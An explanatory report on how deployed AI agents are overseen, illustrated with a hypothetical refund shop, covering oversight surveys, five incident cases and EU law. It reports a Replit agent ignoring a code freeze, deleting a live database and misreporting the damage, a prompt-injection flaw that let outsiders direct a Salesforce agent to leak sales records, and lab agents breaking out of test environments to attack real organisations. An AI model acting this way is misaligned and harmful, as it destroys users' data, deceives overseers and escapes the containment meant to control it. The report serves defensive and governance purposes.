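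Claude also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 11% of those stops, it asked for approval or confirmation. Stopping to ask is useful when a request is vague, but the shop couldn't rely on it against prompt injection, because a model fooled by instructions in a gift note has no reason to ask.

The API data cover a wider range of agents. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls. Of these, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

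These averages are reassuring about the typical tool call, but they are weak evidence about an agent like the shop's, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering and only a few per cent were for customer service. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The shop's agent sends one in every successful refund, so one of its three tool calls would count as irreversible. Anthropic also can't see its own customers' whole systems, so it may miss a review that takes place after the call, and some of the riskiest actions may have been simulations.

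Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

### What do "human in the loop" and "observability" mean?

The figures for human involvement (68%, 74%, 59.8% and 73%) measure different things, even though they are similar in size. The shop's agent could be counted in all four without having any approval gates.

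| Figure | What it counts | Could the refund agent count without an approval gate? |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (Pan and colleagues) | Systems that need input from their user within ten steps | Yes, because it stops after seven steps and waits for the customer's next message |
| 74% (Pan and colleagues) | Systems that use expert review, manual citation checks, crowdsourced evaluation or red teaming by people | Yes, if someone reads a few replies each month |
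| 59.8% (LangChain) | Respondents who use human review to evaluate agents | Yes, for the same reason |
| 73% (Anthropic) | Tool calls that appear to involve a person in some way | Possibly, because a customer is taking part in the conversation |

The 68% figure is the easiest to misread. Pan and colleagues describe these systems as taking at most ten steps "before human intervention", but their questionnaire asked when "user input" is required, and it defined the user as whoever directly uses the system, including other software. The figure therefore doesn't show that a supervisor checks the work. The refund agent's user is the customer, whose only supervision is to complain if the refund is too small. She may keep quiet if the agent refunds $400 for a $40 kettle.

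Some of the 68% do have real supervision. The engineers who carry out their agent's recommendations decide what happens, and so do the nurses who check an AI agent's insurance work. But the survey question doesn't distinguish these systems from a chat that pauses for the next message. It would be better to ask which actions the agent can't complete until someone other than the requester approves them.

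"Observability" is an equally loose term. A company that charts how many refunds its agent issues and how many fail could truthfully claim to have observability, even though the chart wouldn't distinguish a $400 refund from a $40 one. LangChain's 62% figure for detailed tracing is more informative, since those respondents can inspect individual steps and tool calls. But it doesn't show whether their traces include the refund amounts, how long they keep the traces, or whether anyone looks at them before a customer complains.

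### Who is missing from the samples?

Respondents to both surveys volunteered, and companies chose whether to let their teams be interviewed. Pan and colleagues say that their interviews are concentrated in the Americas and that their respondents probably come disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. They present the results as evidence of how developers approach the work, "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

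The questions about evaluation, frameworks and priorities were in an optional second half of the survey, which helps explain why only about 30 of the 86 respondents answered them. Those who continued after finishing the main survey may well be more conscientious than the developers who stopped there.

LangChain's sample of 1,340 people is larger but wasn't randomly chosen, so its results could be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is under three percentage points. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology, and about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain often reports the results as shares of organisations, although several respondents could have come from the same company. Because LangChain sells tracing and evaluation tools, the customers and followers who heard about its survey are likely to trace and test their agents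 more than most.

The surveys probably make oversight look more common than it is. A developer who put an agent online in an afternoon and never checked on it is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about evaluation methods. Pan and colleagues also chose to study successful deployments, so companies that withdrew an agent after it caused trouble are mostly missing. The most cautious banks and hospitals may forbid their staff to discuss their systems, which could cause some bias in the other direction.

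Larger surveys of the same kind wouldn't fix this. They also couldn't show whether oversight prevents harm, because neither survey compares how often supervised and unsupervised agents make serious mistakes. The AI Agent Index doesn't help either, because it examined what vendors publish, not how their customers set up agents. Direct audits would be more informative. An auditor could pick deployed agents at random, look at what their credentials allow, and check what happens when someone requests a refund they aren't owed. Pan and colleagues say they are working on audits of deployed systems.

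### Does practice from 2025 still hold?

The surveys cover agents from 2025. Ten of the interviewed teams named their models, which were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Several newer generations of models have come out since. Better models can work for longer without help, which weakens one of the main reasons teams gave for limiting their agents' autonomy.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so most people were still using it for short jobs. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

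People also use these tools more now. A later Anthropic study, covering October 2025 to April 2026, reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who works with an agent for half the working week is unlikely to read every approval prompt. Many users also no longer have to choose whether to turn off approval, the choice covered by the earlier figures, because the automatic classifier is now the default for most subscribers.

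The 2025 figures probably overstate how often people check each action a coding agent takes today. If an agent took 300 steps and needed approval every ten, for example, its user would have to respond 30 times, and most users won't put up with that for long. Human involvement is also lower on complex tasks, which supports the same conclusion.

Agents that do short, well-defined jobs may have changed less. The kettle refund takes seven steps however capable the model is, and a better model doesn't make it harder for a manager to approve large refunds. The shop would see a bigger change if it gave its agent a longer job, such as clearing a whole day's complaints and chasing the courier for compensation.

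Pan and colleagues think human involvement could remain a deliberate part of agent design even as models improve. One reason to agree is that teams also relied on people because they had no good automated way to check whether the agent was right. A more capable model doesn't solve that problem, and longer runs make it worse. A reviewer can read the kettle trace in a minute, but she'll need tests and monitors to find the parts of a 300-step trace that need her attention.

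## Which layer failed when deployed agents caused harm?

Harm from an agent can start in the model, the framework, the hosted platform or the developer's configuration, and often more than one of these has to fail. The five cases below date from 2025 and 2026. In one, an agent deleted a live database, and in another, agents broke into organisations from test environments. The other three are security flaws that researchers found and vendors repaired, with no publicly identified victims.

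### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a hosted service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

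The model failed, since it ignored an instruction and then gave its user false information about the damage. But the code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one. If it had, the agent would have deleted test data instead.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the service would separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code. The separation matters more because it protects customers who don't know they need it. A professional developer might have set up two databases unprompted, but Replit sells its service partly to people who can't program, so the platform bears most of the responsibility for this gap.

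Requiring approval for destructive commands would probably have helped too, but Lemkin would have had to recognise the dangerous command among the routine ones. Credentials that couldn't delete live records would have been more reliable.

### A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce

Noma Security, which looks for weaknesses in AI products, reported a flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Noma named it ForcedLeak and rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The flaw allowed prompt injection. An outsider could submit text through a business's public enquiry form that led the business's agent to send sales records, such as customers' contact details, to an outside address. Noma presented this as a research finding, not an actual theft.

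The agent's model followed instructions from a stranger. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses should still have limited where the data could go, but it failed because one address on it had lapsed. Salesforce recovered the address and, from 8 September, stopped Agentforce from sending data to addresses that weren't on the list.

Salesforce made the change in its own service, so the restriction protected even customers who had forgotten about the agent, and nobody had to install anything. Some customers may have had to add legitimate addresses to the list, but an agent that can't reach a useful website is a much smaller problem than one that leaks sales records.

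Central repair leaves customers dependent on the vendor's speed. About six weeks passed between Noma's report and the new restriction, and customers had no particular reason to suspect the flaw until Noma published its findings on 25 September. A business could still have reduced the possible damage by denying sales records to any agent that read public enquiries, if the agent could do its job without them.

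### The flaw in langchain-core

The most serious LangChain flaw of the period, CVE-2025-68664, was in langchain-core, the package on which the rest of the framework depends. (CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public numbering system for security flaws.) OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and a publication date of 23 December 2025.

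The flaw was in how LangChain saves and reloads data. To save an agent's conversation, a program converts the objects in its memory into text, a process called serialization, and later rebuilds the objects from that text. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved label so that the loading code can recognise them. The saving code failed to neutralise this label when it appeared in ordinary data, so the loading code could treat data from a stranger as one of LangChain's own objects.

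An attacker could use this to obtain secrets from the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys. According to OSV's fuller advisory, *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), this was possible because of an unsafe default: the loading functions read secrets from the environment unless the developer turned the option off. An attacker could also make the program create certain LangChain objects, some of which contact a network or work with files. Existing checks limited this to LangChain's own trusted packages.

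The advisory lists twelve uses of LangChain that could expose an application, including some older streaming functions and a component for storing chat histories. It identifies fields in the model's response as the most common route of attack, because prompt injection can influence them. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if its developer never loaded an untrusted file.

The worst outcome for the shop would be the theft of its payment key. A thief with the key could contact the payment company directly, so the manager would never receive an approval request and the policy engine would have no tool call to check. A daily limit on the key would still work. If the shop had kept the key in a vault outside the agent's process, as Claude Managed Agents does for connected tools, this flaw could not have exposed it.

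Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, emphasises that it was in the core library, not an integration. Avoiding the optional packages that worried Mhangami would therefore not have helped.

LangChain fixed the bug in its saving code in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. It also changed an unsafe default, so the loading functions no longer read environment secrets unless told to, and restricted which objects those functions would rebuild.

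### The flaws publicised in March 2026

The Hacker News (2026) publicized this flaw in March, along with two others in LangChain and LangGraph, but only one of the three was new. The LangGraph flaw had been public since 10 December, so a developer who learned of it from the news had missed a fix that was already three months old. Two more LangChain advisories followed in May and June.

| Flaw | Type and possible consequence | Severity | Advisory published | Fixed versions |
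|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644, LangGraph's SQLite checkpoint package | SQL injection: manipulated queries to the database of saved agent states | 7.3 | 10 December 2025 | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2025-68664, langchain-core | Unsafe loading of data: leaked keys and passwords | 9.3 | 23 December 2025 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-34070, langchain-core | Path traversal: files read from the computer running the agent | 7.5 | 30 March 2026 | 1.2.22, later 0.3.86 |
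| CVE-2026-44843, langchain-core | Unsafe loading of data: creation of LangChain objects with an attacker's settings | 8.2 | 8 May 2026 | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2026-55443, LangChain | Path traversal: files read outside the permitted folder | 5.1 | 16 June 2026 | 1.3.9 |

OSV's official advisory, *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), limits the LangGraph flaw to applications that let untrusted users choose the field names in a search of saved states. An agent that saves its state but offers no such search wouldn't meet that condition. The Hacker News makes a broader claim, describing this flaw and the two others in its article as ways to take data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment". MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made a day after publication and can't rule out later attacks.

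The new flaw in March, CVE-2026-34070, affected applications that passed user-influenced configuration to LangChain's functions for loading prompts. *CVE-2026-34070 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that the functions would read only certain types of file, such as text files. This limits the flaw, but developers may keep customer data or configuration in those formats. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2193* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5.

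In May, developers who had upgraded because of the December flaw had to upgrade again. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) explains that some older parts of LangChain still let the loading code rebuild more kinds of object than they needed. The same release closed another gap in the check for secrets. Applications that reduced each request to a plain message before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed. The shop could have done this by accepting only the text of a customer's complaint and discarding any structured data sent with it. This would have been good practice even without a known flaw.

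The June flaw affected a component that some developers would have used as a safeguard. OSV's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026) reports that LangChain's file-search middleware and some of its loading functions didn't always stay within the folder they were supposed to search. A developer who chose a folder of product manuals might have assumed that the agent couldn't reach any other files. A sandbox containing only those manuals would have protected the other files even when the middleware failed.

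### How a fix reaches an agent

A framework's maintainers can publish a repaired version, but they can't install it in programs that run on other people's computers. The shop's agent might depend on the following packages. (The connector and its version requirement are invented.)

```
refund-agent
  langchain
    langchain-core 1.2.4         contains the December flaw
  returns-connector 2.1
    requires langchain-core below 1.2.5
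```

To get the fix, the shop would have to go through these steps:

1. Someone learns that the agent contains langchain-core. The developer may have installed only LangChain, which brought the other package with it.
2. The developer requests version 1.2.5. Until then, the project's lock file, which records exact package versions, makes every new installation use 1.2.4.
3. The installation fails because the returns connector doesn't accept 1.2.5. The shop has to wait for the connector's maker to update it, or remove it.
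4. The developer reruns the agent's tests and builds a new copy of the application.
5. The shop replaces every running copy, including the forgotten prototype on a colleague's server.

The published fix doesn't protect the shop until the last step. Until then, it may even increase the danger, because attackers can also read the advisory and learn where the weakness is. The shop should also replace any key that the old version could have exposed, because upgrading doesn't invalidate a stolen key.

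TechRadar, citing The Hacker News, reports that the affected projects are downloaded more than 60 million times a week combined. That figure indicates how widely a fix has to spread, but not how many agents remained vulnerable, partly because a new download may still be an old version.

Security fixes can also break working code, which gives developers a reason to delay installing them. LangChain's *Release policy* reserves breaking changes for major versions, such as 2.0, but the December fix included three in patch releases, among them the new default for secrets. LangChain was right to make an exception, and according to OSV, most users didn't need to change their code. But a team whose agent stopped working after the upgrade might have returned to the vulnerable version while it looked for the cause.

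Automated scanners help by comparing a project's packages with databases of known flaws, but the databases contain mistakes. The OSV database has two entries for the same flaw in langchain-core. The fuller entry gives 0.3.81 as the only fix and lists no affected 1.x versions, so a scanner relying on it alone would wrongly treat version 1.2.4 as unaffected. The other entry's list of affected releases includes 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7, although according to its own description 1.2.5 contains the fix. Developers should therefore read the description when a scanner gives a surprising result.

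On a hosted service, one company does most of this work. When LangChain fixes a flaw in LangSmith, it can install the fix itself. After it publishes a fix for the framework, developers still have to update their own copies.

### The end of maintenance for LangChain 0.3

LangChain is maintaining LangChain 0.3 and LangGraph 0.4 until December 2026, which means it still supplies security patches and fixes critical bugs but adds no features. Under its version policy, older versions get only "community support", so their users can no longer count on the company for patches.

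When maintenance of LangChain 0.3 ends, agents built on it will keep running and will retain existing fixes. But if someone finds a new flaw in January 2027, LangChain may fix it only in the 1.x series. Users of 0.3 would then have to upgrade, adapt the fix themselves or rely on a volunteer to do so. Meanwhile, an attacker could study the public fix and check whether 0.3 has the same flaw.

Users of the 0.3 series have already had to wait longer for some fixes. CodSpeed's *fix(core): backport path-traversal fix to v0.3* (2026) records that the March fix was adapted for 0.3 about a month after the original change. PulseAugur's *LangChain releases multiple updates, including security fixes and new features*, an automated digest of release notes, lists the adapted fix under version 0.3.86. For the June flaw, GitLab lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected and gives no fixed version in the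 0.3 series.

LangChain 1.0 came out in October 2025, so developers have had about 14 months to migrate. That is reasonable notice for a team that maintains its agent, but it won't help a small shop whose only programmer left after building the refund agent, especially if nobody else knows which framework it uses.

A shop that does move should treat the move as more than a software update. Suppose its old agent sends large refunds to a manager for approval through code that the new version no longer supports. The developer must rebuild and test that approval step, because a successful $40 refund won't show whether the agent still pauses at $180. The shop will face the same work again when LangChain 2.0 comes out, since version 1.0 will then enter maintenance for at least a year.

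### Laboratories' test environments

Several incidents in 2026 show that even well-funded teams find isolation hard to configure. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, attributes a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to a group of OpenAI's own agents. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The models carried out the intrusions, but the laboratories had configured the environments that failed to contain them. A test network with no route to outside systems would have kept the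 attacks within the test. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations while it improved its controls, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of its training. An ordinary refund agent has no reason to attack anyone, but the shop using it has far fewer people than these laboratories to check that its sandbox is closed.

### Which layer fails most often?

These cases can't answer that question, because some kinds of failure are more likely to become public than others. When a researcher finds a flaw in a popular framework, the maintainers usually publish an advisory and the flaw gets an identification number. No one has a reason to issue an advisory when a shop gives its agent a payment key with no spending limit. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) excludes problems that affect only its users and involve no vulnerability under LangChain's control. The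 exclusion is sensible given what LangChain can repair, but it keeps many developers' mistakes out of the company's records.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose developers' configuration causes 900 incidents in a year and framework flaws cause 100. If 1% of the configuration incidents and half of the framework incidents become public, the public record will contain 9 configuration incidents and 50 framework incidents. Frameworks would appear to cause 85% of incidents when they caused 10%. The actual rates of publicity are unknown, so the real distortion could be smaller or larger.

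Severity scores don't solve this. The langchain-core flaw scored 9.3 because of what an attacker could do with it, and Lemkin's deleted database has no such score. The scores also don't measure how many developers used the vulnerable functions, or how many of them kept valuable keys where the flaw could expose them. A less severe mistake that thousands of developers make could easily cause more harm in total.

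Assigning each incident to one layer also involves judgement. Replit's model ignored an instruction, the platform let it reach the live database, and the customer trusted the model to follow the instruction. A reader could blame the model because it made the first mistake, or the platform because changing it would be the most dependable fix. The table below lists more than one layer where several contributed.

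A better estimate would need a random sample of deployed agents and a record of everything that went wrong with them, including small losses and near misses. The companies would also have to assign causes by the same rules. Without such data, the cases are more useful for choosing controls than for ranking layers. They give good reason to keep keys outside the agent's process and development work away from live data, whichever layer turns out to fail most.

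| Case | Damage | Layers that failed | Control that would have stopped or contained it | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database deleted, then restored | Model and platform | Separate development and live databases, or credentials that can't delete live data | Lemkin restored the data; Replit changed the platform |
| Agentforce, July to September 2025 | No publicly reported theft; sales records at risk | Model and platform | An up-to-date list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model | Salesforce, for all customers |
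| langchain-core, December 2025 | No victims identified in the advisories; keys and passwords at risk | Framework, including an unsafe default | Keys in a vault outside the agent's process; a limit on the payment key would reduce losses | LangChain published the fix; each developer had to install it |
| Other LangChain and LangGraph flaws publicised in March 2026 | No victims identified in the advisories; files and saved states at risk | Framework, in applications that accepted certain untrusted input | Strict checks on input, and a sandbox without sensitive files | LangChain published the fixes; each developer had to install them |
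| Laboratories' tests, 2026 | Intrusions into real organisations | Model and the laboratories' configuration | A test network with no route to outside systems | Anthropic and OpenAI changed or paused their own work; the affected organisations had to secure their systems |

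## What does the law require of vendors and developers?

The EU's AI Act places few requirements on a shop that runs a refund agent but many on one that uses an agent to screen job applicants. In both cases, most of the duties fall on the shop because it built the agent and chose its purpose. Someone the agent harms can usually bring any claim against the shop, regardless of what the shop and its vendors have agreed.

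Suppose the shop builds a second agent that reads applications for warehouse jobs, scores them and sends the best 20 out of 300 to a recruiter. (The shop's figures are again illustrative.)

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers, rather than to vendors and developers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes the definitions of both roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a firm can be a provider without selling anything.

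The shop wrote and uses both of its agents, so it is probably the provider and the deployer of each. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* takes the same view of companies that put their own agents into service, and adds that the model provider's compliance work doesn't cover the agent.

The position of vendors is less clear. LangChain's library can't produce output until a developer connects a model to it, so it looks like a component rather than an AI system. A platform that combines a model with a harness, such as Claude Managed Agents, could itself be an AI system.

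The AI Act never mentions agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions. But the definition includes systems that generate "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a tool call that pays out €40 seems to fit that easily.

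### The refund agent under the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are mostly safety components of regulated products or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which don't include refunds for broken kettles.

The shop still has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026. It also has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the EU softened this year. It must not use the agent for prohibited practices. For example, an agent that pressured confused elderly customers into dropping valid claims might break the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, if the pressure was likely to cause them significant harm.

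The AI Act doesn't require the shop to limit refunds, have a manager approve them or keep traces. If the agent refunds €400 for a €40 kettle, the shop loses money but doesn't break the Act. Most AI systems are in the same position. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

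The Act leaves consumer protection law intact, so a customer whose kettle arrived cracked has the same rights whether an agent or a clerk rejects her complaint. Data protection law also covers the address and photographs in the complaint.

### The agent that screens applicants

Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of draft examples, classifies a tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview as high-risk. It exempts tools that only schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or organise CVs in a searchable database. An agent that does these jobs and also ranks applicants isn't exempt, because ranking is one of its purposes. The exemptions also don't cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work.

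Human involvement doesn't by itself change a system's classification. In the Commission's examples, a ranking tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, or merely improves work a person has already completed. The shop's recruiter chooses from the 20 applicants the agent sends her, so the agent has already screened out the other 280.

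These examples come from the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which wouldn't bind the courts even once adopted. The Commission set a deadline of 23 July 2026 for public comments. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

A firm can become the provider of a high-risk system without writing one from scratch. Under European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended text as of 27 July 2026, the outcomes for the shop would be as follows:

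| What the shop does | Provider of the screening agent |
|---|---|
| Builds it with LangChain and uses it under its own name | The shop |
| Buys a finished screening agent and uses it as instructed | The seller; the shop is only a deployer |
| Buys one and puts its own name on it | The shop, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Buys one and substantially modifies it | The shop |
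| Takes a general office assistant that isn't classed as high-risk and has it rank applicants | The shop |

The last case is the easiest to get into by accident. With a framework or a visual builder, an employee could turn a general assistant into a screening agent by writing a few sentences of instructions, and the software would not warn her that the shop had taken on a provider's duties.

A vendor can also be the provider. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them. For example, a vendor whose terms forbid hiring decisions but whose advertisements show a CV-ranking agent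 may owe a provider's duties itself, if its platform qualifies as an AI system.

### What suppliers owe the provider

The shop can't meet a provider's duties without help because it doesn't know, for example, how its model was trained or when a platform will change the harness. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools, services and components to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully.

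For the screening agent, a useful agreement with a platform would cover access to session logs, the system's known failures, notice before the vendor changes the model or harness, and a way to test the new version first. The Act doesn't list these items. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help a small company with little chance of negotiating with a large vendor.

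Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says their makers should be encouraged to document their work but not forced to meet the value-chain duties. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones. So LangChain doesn't need an agreement with the shop for the library it publishes under the MIT licence, but it would probably need one for LangSmith if the screening agent used that paid service. The shop's duties are the same either way, so if it builds on a free framework, it has to find out for itself what a commercial supplier would have had to tell it.

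Publishing the screening agent's code doesn't exempt the shop either. The Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems.

Under Article 25(2), when a firm becomes the provider of a system by modifying or repurposing it, the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious vendor has good reason to include this restriction. If the shop repurposes the vendor's assistant for hiring despite the restriction, it takes on the provider's duties without a right to this help.

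According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), these rules aim to ensure that providers who depend on outside suppliers can comply in full. The open-source exemption and the vendor's opt-out both work against that aim, though requiring volunteers to sign agreements with every firm that downloads their code would be impractical.

### Logs and human oversight

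The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are for identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and for helping the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

The article doesn't specify which fields to record for a screening agent. A trace with only OpenTelemetry's required and recommended fields would show that the agent called its scoring tool 300 times, but not the scores or the applications. Nobody could use it to discover that the agent was marking down people with career gaps, so it would be hard to argue that the record served its purpose.

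The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The shop plans to delete most of its refund agent's traces after seven days, and doing the same for the screening agent could break this rule. On a hosted platform, the vendor may hold the logs, so the shop needs a contract that lets it retrieve them.

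Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

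An approve button doesn't meet this standard by itself. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had one and stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With the screening agent, the recruiter also never sees the rejected applications. She would need 14 hours to read all 280 at three minutes each, but she could read a random 28 in under an hour and a half. If several were better than the ones on her shortlist, she would know something was wrong, and she would need the authority to set the ranking aside.

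Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that illegally discriminated against applicants could cause one even if nobody was physically hurt.

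### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. The reasons given in the law are that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late. National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July.

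| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date are subject to the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's FAQ gives that date as 2 August 2026, but a firm relying on the exception should check the date against Article 111 of the amended Act. The exception is unlikely to cover an agent for long, because developers keep changing their agents' models, instructions and tools.

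Such changes will also cause difficulty once the duties apply. A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If the platform vendor updates its harness and the screening agent's rankings shift, the shop has to work out whether its agent still meets the requirements, even though the shop changed nothing. It could make this easier by describing expected changes in the original assessment, such as a new model version that has to pass a fixed set of tests before release.

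*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The Act doesn't mention drift, but this interpretation is sensible because a provider that can't tell whether its system has changed can hardly show that the system still meets the requirements. The paper advises providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities between suppliers.

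Employers remain bound by other laws during the postponement to December 2027. Equality law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer uses an agent. The EU's data protection regulation also restricts decisions that significantly affect people if no human takes a meaningful part in them.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act is enforced mainly through regulators and gives injured people no general right to compensation. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if nobody was negligent. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the previous directive.

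The new Directive makes clear that software is a product. Recital 13, reproduced by Lexaris, includes software used over a network or as a service, and treats software developers, including providers under the AI Act, as manufacturers. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* adds that the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product.

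The Directive would do little for the people our two agents are most likely to harm. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that only natural persons can claim, so the shop can't use the Directive to recover an overpaid €360 from a vendor. A customer who didn't get her €40 can't use it either, because the Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Discrimination alone isn't a ground for compensation under the Directive, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law.

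It would matter more if the shop launched a photo-printing agent that deleted a customer's only copies of her wedding pictures. She could claim against the shop as the manufacturer and, if a defect in a commercial platform had caused the loss, also against the platform's vendor as the maker of a component. A court could order the shop to disclose evidence, such as its traces, and could presume that the agent was defective if the shop refused.

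The shop also couldn't necessarily defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when released, because that defence fails if the defect comes from a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A shop that kept using an old version of langchain-core for months after LangChain fixed a flaw in it would have a weak defence if that flaw led to the loss.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A volunteer's library is clearly exempt, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product. A free framework from a company that sells related services is a harder case. LangChain's library is free, for example, but a court might consider it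 commercial because it brings customers to LangSmith.

### Can a business disown its agent?

An early legal case on this question began in Canada in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

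In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The airline had argued, in the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

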